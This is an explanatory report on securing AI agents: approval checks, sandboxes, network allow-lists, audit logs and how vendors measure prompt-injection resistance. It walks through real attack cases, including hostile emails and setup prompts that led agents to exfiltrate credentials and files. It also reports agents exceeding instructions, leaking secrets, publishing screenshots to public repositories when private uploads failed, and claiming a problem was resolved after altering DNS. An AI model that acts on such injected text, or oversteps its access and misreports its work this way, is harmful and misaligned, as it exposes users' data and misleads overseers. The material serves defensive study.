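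If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

In an early test, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

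Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the check by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks include the ones Anthropic had seen, but auto mode also improved on a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen. On that set, it caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

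Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Some of that difference may come from who chose each mode and what they were working on.

In a commissioned test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode. This is encouraging, but other attacks may still work. Later in August, Willison described security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode's check blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program.

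#### OpenAI's advice and its own practice

Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

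Manual approval at the sandbox boundary would have produced 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI, by contrast, advises confirming every MCP operation. The situations differ because an MCP tool often acts on an outside service, where a sandbox on the developer's machine can't contain the result. Even so, users are unlikely to review every read operation carefully, so a deployer should reserve approval for calls that could do real harm.

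Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of check to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At the software company, a checking model could reduce routine interruptions, but it shouldn't replace the blocks and caps in code.

### Limits that no model decides

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Willison and Rehberger both favour running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, and keeping home directories, keys and cloud credentials out of the agents' reach. These limits are deterministic controls, meaning ordinary code enforces them the same way whatever the model has read.

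Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt also asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on the user's wishes had little to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented this.

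Sandboxes can also reduce approval fatigue, because an agent needs less supervision when it can do less damage. Adding one to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. Codex turns off network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

The main drawback of a sandbox is that some legitimate work fails. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking software tests and project builds. Many tools then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers encourage users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. Anthropic's customers also found that their security software couldn't monitor the agent inside its virtual machine.

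The sandbox's strictness should depend partly on who is using the agent. A developer may be able to judge whether a command should run outside the sandbox, but an office worker usually can't. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed boundary for such users instead of asking them to approve exceptions.

### Why a permitted destination can still leak data

Companies often restrict an agent's network access with an allow-list of destinations. For its own coding agents, OpenAI (2026) allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The usual mistake with such a list is to assume that data is safe at any address owned by a trusted company.

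The email service Superhuman let its AI assistant load images from a Google domain that also hosts a form service, which can store data from anyone. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that a hostile email could make the assistant send content from dozens of private messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman has since fixed the problem.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar weakness. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent's network allow-list included Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads from any customer. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account without the network check blocking it.

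Anthropic now considers an allow-list entry a "capability grant", because it permits everything the agent can do at that address. It fixed this by checking the account as well as the destination, so requests to its service pass only if they carry the token issued for that session. For each permitted destination, a reviewer should ask who can open an account there and who can read what the agent sends. If strangers can do both, the destination is an outbound channel unless code also restricts the account.

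An agent that is only allowed to load content can still leak data, as Superhuman's assistant did by loading images. Actions that seem internal can leak data too. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, so opening an email could send data to an attacker. The reviewer needs to check what happens to a message after the agent sends it, including what the recipient's software loads.

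### What Lockdown Mode closes and what it costs

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks many outbound channels without relying on a model to evaluate each request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it launched for enterprise plans in February 2026 and began rolling out to personal accounts on June 4. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

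OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions and the exceptions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | Results may be old or missing |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT can't retrieve them | Image uploads and generation still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | No long research reports or tasks carried out by the agent |
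| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access | Programs can't fetch live data |
| File downloads for analysis | Off | The user has to upload files by hand |
| Apps on personal and self-serve business accounts | Limits on live access and changes | Some features, such as shopping agents, don't work |
| Apps in managed company workspaces | Administrators choose | Depends on what they allow |
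| Network access in Codex | No change | None |

Memory, file uploads and shared conversations also work as before. OpenAI says data could still leak through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

In a managed workspace, much of the protection depends on which apps the administrators allow. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see. It considers reading data through a trusted app less risky, but this can still let an attacker steal private data through a prompt injection. Administrators therefore have to check who can see the result of each action, much as they would for a destination on an allow-list.

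Users of personal and self-serve business accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is useful when a task needs live information, but it also lets users remove the protection because they find the restrictions inconvenient. A company that uses Codex has to restrict Codex's network access separately.

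## Recording what the agent did and on whose authority

Even with limits and approvals in place, some harmful actions will get through. A $500 daily cap on refunds still lets an attacker collect up to $500 a day until somebody notices. To find those refunds, the company needs an audit record of every refund that shows who asked for it, which agent issued it, what input the agent acted on, under what authority it acted and what the result was.

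### What a missing record costs

Without audit records, a company tends to discover an attack late, often because an outsider reports it. It then can't tell how far the attack went. If an attacker used one ticket to fool the refund agent and nothing links refunds to tickets, someone has to check every refund the agent has made. The company also doesn't know which credentials the attacker reached, so it has to replace them all or risk leaving a stolen one active.

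Companies face the same problems when an agent leaks data with no attacker involved. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by the security vendor NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a settings file containing an access token. The file also held production passwords and a token for the human resources system. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time.

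When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant printed all of the computer's environment variables, which contained more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials. TechRadar reports no misuse of them. The company still had to work out which credentials to replace, and a record of every file and variable the assistant had read would have shown which ones.

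*PixelLeak*, published by the security vendor Glow on September 29, 2026, reports a much larger leak of more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. The developers had asked coding agents to show reviewers how a visual change looked. The agents worked from a command line, where they couldn't attach images, so some created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

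At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. The manufacturer's security team had missed them because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and used the employee's personal GitHub account. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, so an audit of the company's GitHub account would not have found them. A log kept by the program running the agent would have contained the command that created the public repository.

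At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill (a set of reusable instructions). They went on to upload over a thousand images and recordings. Glow didn't start notifying organisations until September 9.

Glow sells software that protects laptops and other devices, so these findings help its business. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that Glow hasn't explained how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded them. Developers at about a third of the organisations also used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots, so some leaks may have started with a developer's choice of tool. The basic behaviour is easier to believe, because Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public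 GitHub repos* (2026) describes a test in which Glow reproduced it with Claude Code.

GitHub added image attachments to its command-line tool on September 1, according to Mynavi News. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* says the feature is still missing for private repositories, but Mynavi News gives the version number and the permissions the feature requires. Agents that saved the old method as a skill may keep using it.

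### Why the usual logs look normal

Some companies keep only the agent's final answers. In the credential case, those answers would have been ten ordinary code reviews. In Tenet's firewall demonstration, the agent changed the company's DNS records and reported the problem as resolved, so a log of its answers would have recorded a success.

A log of actions doesn't show who acted if several agents and people share an account. If they all issue refunds as "support-service", the payment system will record legitimate and fraudulent refunds in the same way. In the procurement example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". Giving each agent its own account would show which agent acted, but not what text led it to act.

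The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% said they could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Agents used shared service accounts at 43% of organisations and human users' identities at 31%. Only 36% gave agents dedicated identities, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, and 12% weren't sure how their systems represented an agent. Respondents could give more than one answer because many organisations use several methods.

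The survey asked 228 people for their opinions but did not test whether they could distinguish the two kinds of activity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence, though the question about shared accounts was fairly concrete. In another alliance survey, commissioned by the identity vendor Strata, 84% of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls.

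### What to record

Suppose a logged-in customer files a ticket asking for a $72 refund. A reading run, which has no access to payments, extracts the category, priority and order number. A second run uses those fields to request the refund. Because the amount is above the $50 limit, ordinary code asks a staff member to approve it. The audit record could look like this:

| Field | What the code stores | Entry for this refund |
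|---|---|---|
| Record and time | A unique number and the times of the request and result | A-20931; requested 14:02, completed 14:06 |
| Requester | Whose request started the work, and how the company identified them | Customer 20417, identified by login |
| Agent identity | The agent's own account, its run, and the version of its model and instructions | refund-agent, run R-502, configuration 31 |
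| Delegation | The original request and the run that passed on the work | Request Q-8846, passed on by ticket-reader, run R-501 |
| Source items read | Each item, its writer and a fingerprint of its text | Order 90552 from the company database; fields from R-501, which read ticket 48213 by customer 20417 (untrusted) |
| Tool and arguments | The exact call | issue_refund: order 90552, $72, original card |
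| Credential | Its identifier, permissions and expiry time, but not the secret itself | K-117: one refund on order 90552, expires 14:30 |
| Authorisation decision | Each rule the code applied and the outcome | Order belongs to customer: pass. Above $50: ask a person. Daily total of $382 out of $500: pass |
| Approver | Who decided, when, and what they saw | Employee 31 at 14:05; saw the order, amount and card |
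| Result | The response from the system that acted | Accepted as payment refund 66107 |

As with approval requests, ordinary code should write the entry from the call itself, including when the call is refused. It should save the request before it runs the tool and add the result afterwards. If the program crashes in between, the company will still know that the agent tried to issue a refund.

The fingerprint is a short value computed from the text. If the customer edits the ticket later, its fingerprint will no longer match the recorded one, so an investigator will know that the agent read something different. The company also needs a stored copy of the original to find out what the agent read.

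The approver field should never be empty. If a rule allowed the refund automatically, the code should write "none required" and identify the rule. Otherwise nobody can tell an automatic refund from one whose approval the system failed to save. Storing what the approver saw helps show whether they were careless or received a misleading request.

If the company learns two weeks later that the ticket was fraudulent, an investigator can search for every action that resulted from ticket 48213, or from any other ticket by customer 20417, and see how much each one cost. The credential for this refund expired the same afternoon, so no one needs to revoke it.

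Auth0, which sells identity software, proposes recording who initiated an action, how they delegated it, which permission the agent used and what approvals it received. These details establish on whose authority the agent acted. A company investigating a prompt injection also needs the source items the agent read, since one of them will contain the attacker's text.

The source list can't prove which item influenced the model. If the agent read ten web pages before sending an email, any of them could have influenced the email. Running the agent again may not identify the cause, because identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the six agencies note. The cause is easier to find in short runs with few sources.

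### Following work from one agent to another

When one agent gives work to another, the second agent's log may name only the first as the requester. To trace the work back to a person, the company needs an identifier that stays with it throughout. For the refund, that would work as follows:

1. When the ticket arrives, ordinary code creates request number Q-8846 and stores the customer's identity with it.
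2. The code starts the reading run, R-501, and attaches Q-8846 to it.
3. When R-501 finishes, the code starts R-502. It attaches the same request number and records R-501 as the parent run.
4. Both numbers accompany the call to the payment system, which saves them with the refund.

An investigator can now trace a suspicious refund back to the ticket, or find every run that a hostile ticket reached. The request number identifies the whole job, and the parent numbers show the order of delegation. A system with only one number per agent would mix together the records of all that agent's jobs.

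The code should carry these numbers in separate fields that the model can't edit. If the model had to copy them into its messages, it could miscopy them or follow an injected instruction to change them. An agent under an attacker's control might also attach the number of someone else's request. The payment system therefore has to check a signature (a value that only the company's own code can produce) and confirm that the run has permission to issue this refund. The six agencies recommend signing authorised commands and authenticating every call between agents. They also want delegations to expire and the chain of grants to be recorded.

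In the ServiceNow case, an ordinary access log would show an administrator's session opening a restricted ticket, which administrators are allowed to do. A record with source items and parent runs would also show that the agent had just read a ticket from a user who lacked that permission and had then passed work to the record agent.

Some products keep incomplete records of delegation. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a change to OpenAI's Codex command-line tool on July 14, 2026. With two GPT-5.6 models, the local log still recorded that a main agent had delegated work to a sub-agent, but the instructions were encrypted, so a developer could not see what the sub-agent had been told to do.

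MCP doesn't fill these gaps either. The security vendor SenseOn notes that the protocol requires no central log and that two MCP servers may describe the same tool call differently. A company that wants comparable entries has to create them in its own code.

The chain can also break when an agent saves a summary of the hostile ticket and another run reads it a month later under a new request number. The company can connect the two runs only if it stores the original request number with the summary.

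### Keeping logs complete, usable and out of the agent's reach

In the part of their May 2026 guidance on accountability, the six agencies warn that agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and delegate work in ways the operator can't see. In their example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and an error occurs. Because each agent handled only part of the job and the logs are scattered, nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it.

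The agencies recommend keeping unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents, and isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs. The company's own code can still record what an agent does by sending entries to a log that the agent's account can't change. If an agent asks to delete records, the agencies say a person should approve the request first. These rules would have saved the logs in the agencies' hypothetical example, where a patching agent deleted them because an employee asked it to clean up.

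The guidance is less helpful on how much to keep. The agencies want comprehensive logs that include prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. They also warn that useful information is hard to find in such logs because they are large, repetitive and loosely structured. They recommend storage-efficient methods but don't specify any. A company could keep a short structured entry for every privileged step and store the full transcripts separately, for less time. It would lose some detail about old incidents, but could still find the actions and the people affected.

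Saving only a random sample of actions would be a poor way to reduce the volume of records. The vendor Kovrr points out that a sampling rate suitable for monitoring performance can leave out 99.9% of the record of who authorised privileged actions. A company can estimate average response times from one call in a thousand, but a sample that small would probably miss a single fraudulent refund.

### Failed calls as an early warning

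An attacker often needs several attempts to find wording that works. David C therefore advises watching for failed tool and API calls, which may reveal an attack early. For example, if three tickets from the same new customer each lead to a refused refund on somebody else's order, the company should investigate before a fourth attempt succeeds. To recognise the pattern, it has to group failures by source item as well as by agent.

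Most failed calls have innocent causes, such as a lost connection. If every failure triggered an alert, staff would soon learn to ignore them, so refusals by the authorisation code deserve more attention than timeouts. Monitoring failed calls also misses attackers who test their attacks elsewhere. Khan tested the Cline injection on a copy of the repository, so those attempts would not have appeared in Cline's own logs.

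Failed calls can also precede harm when nobody is attacking. Mynavi News describes agents that tried to upload screenshots to a private repository and then created a public one. NordLayer's assistant printed every environment variable after it failed to find the settings file. In Yang and colleagues' simulated tasks, models also turned to broader tools after narrow ones failed. A failed call followed by one with wider access is therefore worth an alert, even if the agent was permitted to make both calls.

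### Gaps in vendors' logs

Companies often rely on the audit log that comes with a product, but several vendors' logs have left out important events. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording that it had opened it. An employee could use this to read files without leaving a trace, and the log entry could also go missing by accident. Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, reported the flaw in July 2025. Microsoft fixed it in August but told Pistachio it had no plans to inform customers, so their older logs may be incomplete without their knowing.

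Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes missing records of changes to agents. In tests from late August 2025, Microsoft's Copilot Studio did not log changes to an agent's login requirements, its conversation logging, who could use it, or its published version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public, turned off its conversation log and read its data, leaving no record of the changes or the conversations. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October, but Datadog later found that two of the changes were again logged unreliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

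After a failure in its audit log, OpenAI restored the missing events but could not recover the details of who had acted, such as the user, API key and IP address, because it had not stored them anywhere else. The restored entries can therefore show that someone changed a setting, but not whose credential to revoke.

Vendors also change which activity their audit records cover. MintMCP, which sells software for managing MCP connections, once reported that Anthropic's audit systems excluded all activity in Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced session records with prompts, responses, tool calls and a verified user identity. The beta left out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so two employees using the same agent could leave very different records.

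What gets recorded may also depend on a setting. Anthropic tells administrators to turn on recording before giving people access, because they can't fill gaps later. Microsoft charges for audit logs of other companies' AI applications, records them only if the customer turns them on, and keeps them for 180 days. A company that discovers a leak seven months after it began would no longer have the earliest entries.

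A reviewer should therefore carry out each privileged step in a test account and check that the expected entry appears. Datadog allowed 24 hours for delayed entries. Its later tests show why a company should repeat the check after the product changes, even if the vendor has confirmed a fix.

### The risks of keeping detailed logs

A full transcript contains whatever the agent read, including customers' personal details and any passwords. In NordLayer's case, the assistant wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's tool output, so any log of that output would have contained them too.

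Approval records can also expose secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask about a command again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts and agents' memory files. Scanners often missed these secrets because a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word.

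Automatic redaction will therefore miss some secrets. Keeping secrets out of the model's input is safer. Ordinary code can add the credential when it runs the tool, and log only the credential's identifier. The company can store original tickets and transcripts separately, restrict access to a few people, and delete them sooner. An investigator may then need permission to read a ticket, or may find that the company has deleted it. For most companies that is acceptable, since the short record still identifies the customer, the refund and the people who approved it.

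Logs can also carry an attack. The entry for the fraudulent refund points to the attacker's ticket, and a full transcript contains the ticket's text. If the company asks an agent to investigate, that agent will read the same hostile instructions, as happened with Cloudflare's firewall logs. The six agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and the volume of logs makes some automation hard to avoid. The company can search the fixed fields with ordinary code and give an investigating agent only those fields. It can store the ticket's text under a label that a person can open. If the agent has to read the text, it should have no tools that can change data or send anything out.

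## Testing an agent's security and describing it accurately

Separate accounts, caps, approvals and audit records all take time or limit what an agent can do. A company that believes nobody can fool its agent has little reason to use them, so an exaggerated security claim can do harm even if the product works fairly well.

Suppose a ticket agent can refund up to $50 without approval, and 20% of the prompt injections aimed at it succeed. The average attack gains $10. The company buys a filter that cuts the success rate to 2%, which lowers the average gain to $1 if the refund limit stays the same. The company will probably keep that limit if the vendor says the filter reduces injections. But if the vendor says it stops them, the company may raise the limit to $5,000, and the average attack could then gain $100, ten times as much as before the filter.

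### Claims to stop prompt injection

AppOmni (2025) announced on November 19 that its new product, AgentGuard, "prevents prompt-injection attacks" on ServiceNow's agents. On the same day, it published Costello's demonstration of an attack that succeeded despite ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection. The announcement gave no test results for AgentGuard, so buyers couldn't tell how many attacks the product would miss. A buyer who took "prevents" literally might skip the separate teams and human approvals that Costello's research recommended.

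In an NCSC post less than three weeks later, David C told readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look instead for vendors who understand how their products reduce it. He also warned security teams that some risk will remain whatever they buy.

OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025, when it described its work to protect the ChatGPT Atlas browser. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". This admission is more credible than most vendors' statements because OpenAI sells agents and has a commercial reason to downplay the problem.

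VentureBeat also surveyed 100 technical decision-makers and found that 34.7% of their organisations had bought dedicated defences. Such purchases are a poor measure of safety, although VentureBeat treats the organisations that hadn't made them as unprepared. A company whose agent has no filter but can't send data anywhere may be safer than one whose agent has a filter but uses an administrator's account.

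### What an attack success rate counts

Vendors that publish test results usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on the attacks, the number of tries, the agent's task and the protections in place.

Published prompt-injection results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol come from several tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports two rates from OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic published two more from a test it commissioned. Two others come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which collects attacks from public competitions. Schneier (2026) quotes the earlier Gray Swan result in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the later one.

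| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct injections | Successful attempts | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, indirect injections | Successful attempts | 3.77% |
| Anthropic's commissioned test, with Codex's automatic reviewer | Successful attempts | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's commissioned test, with full access | Successful attempts | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan, July 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
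| Gray Swan, September 2026 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |

A salesperson could quote 0.05% and a competitor 27%, and both would be accurate. The 0.05% figure covers direct injections, which come from the user, so it has little bearing on an agent that reads strangers' tickets. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's rates measure attempts in its test environments, not the chance that a real deployment is breached.

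#### More than one try

Attackers can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on this Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at the hard ones keep failing. A buyer therefore can't reliably calculate the risk over many attempts from the success rate for a single attempt, and should ask the vendor to measure both.

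#### One model in two settings

The 6,000 emails that failed in Irarrázaval's public challenge went to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. Willison notes that its instructions barred it from revealing credentials or running code in response to an email.

According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in Anthropic's February 2026 tests. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

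The email challenge is good evidence that casual attackers will struggle to get a secret out of a well-instructed email assistant. It provides little evidence about how secure the same model is when it clicks through web pages, so a company that adds screen control to its agent needs a new test.

### A claim of zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Code's auto mode resists prompt injection comes from tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic paid. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. The testers used the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of July 17, 2026.

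| Agent | Share of attacks that succeeded | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if the average covers the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's automatic reviewer | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

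Anthropic presents the zero as a result for auto mode, but these attacks almost never worked on its models even without auto mode, which had at most about two successful attacks to prevent. The test is therefore much better evidence about the models than about the check Anthropic added to them. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because GPT-5.6 Sol had 137 failures without the reviewer and 42 with it.

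Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at high, and that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before the article came out, which could change the comparison.

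Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so every model tested faced attacks designed for a different one. This makes the comparison fairer, but a real attacker who wanted to fool Opus 5 would tune the attacks on that model.

Some Anthropic staff claimed more than the article did. In July, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After publication, a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". An agent in auto mode can still combine private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, protected by a check that may fail. Willison wanted to believe the claim but asked for more independent confirmation.

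Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that the attack Rehberger reported in August 2026 achieved code execution against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the configuration. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. But the result is enough to contradict the remark about every attack.

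Crosley points out that this attack wasn't in Trajectory Labs' set, so both results can be correct. Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a hostile instruction. The distinction matters for a benchmark's definitions, but the harm to a developer whose machine runs an attacker's program is the same.

### What zero successes can prove

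To find how high the real success rate could be after a test with no successes, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, this gives about 0.42%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*. At a rate of 0.42%, about 42 of 10,000 such attacks would succeed.

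That calculation treats the 720 attempts as independent, which is doubtful because each scenario ran ten times. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack the next time. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 4.1%.

The truth probably lies between those extremes. A standard approximation divides the 720 attempts by 1 + 9*r*, where *r* measures how closely the runs of one scenario agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With *r* at 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the bound is 2.3%. Nobody can estimate *r* from the auto mode results because every attempt failed. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol would help if Trajectory Labs published them by scenario.

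The same formula tells a tester how many scenarios a claim needs if no attack succeeds:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Independent scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testing new scenarios supports a claim about an agent's security more than repeating existing ones. Repeats are still useful because the agent can act differently on the same prompt.

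The 0.42% and 4.1% figures apply only to attacks that resemble the ones in the test. Attackers look for whatever the test left out, and running the same 72 scenarios more times would not have found the attack from August.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it to beat the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

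Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed an injection, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Some of the twelve defences protect against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. These are the results for defences against prompt injection that bear most closely on agents:

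| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text and tells the model how to treat them | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
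| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The attack success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was almost solved.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can show that serious attempts to break a defence failed, but can never prove the defence robust.

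These rates aren't comparable to the 0.09% in the Trajectory Labs test, because they measure how often the search eventually found a successful attack, not the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The attackers also had unusual help, including the detectors' own confidence scores, and the researchers deliberately allowed a large computing budget. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably have taken longer to break.

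Each of the twelve defences is designed either to prevent attackers from manipulating the model or to detect when they have. None limits an agent's tools in ordinary code, so the study is not evidence against a refund cap enforced in code, which still applies after the model has been manipulated. CaMeL, which restricts how untrusted values can be used, performed best in Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests.

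#### What injection detectors are good for

Injection detectors are attractive because a company can add one without changing its agent. They fail against determined attackers because an injection doesn't have to look hostile. Many of the injections that succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' tests read like routine office notes. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine notes, and combining several detectors didn't solve this problem.

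False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tickets a month, of which ten are hostile. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alerts. Only about one in twelve will be a real attack, so staff may start to ignore the alerts.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A company can reasonably buy one for that purpose, provided it doesn't give the agent more access because a detector is in place.

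### The case that resistance has risen

The leading models have become much harder to fool in a short time, which is a good argument for optimism. In late 2025, attackers given ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports a 0.7% success rate with ten attempts on a later Gray Swan benchmark. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact ratio means little, but the drop is too large for the change of benchmark alone to explain.

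OpenAI reports progress too. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol but 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also retired two older tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

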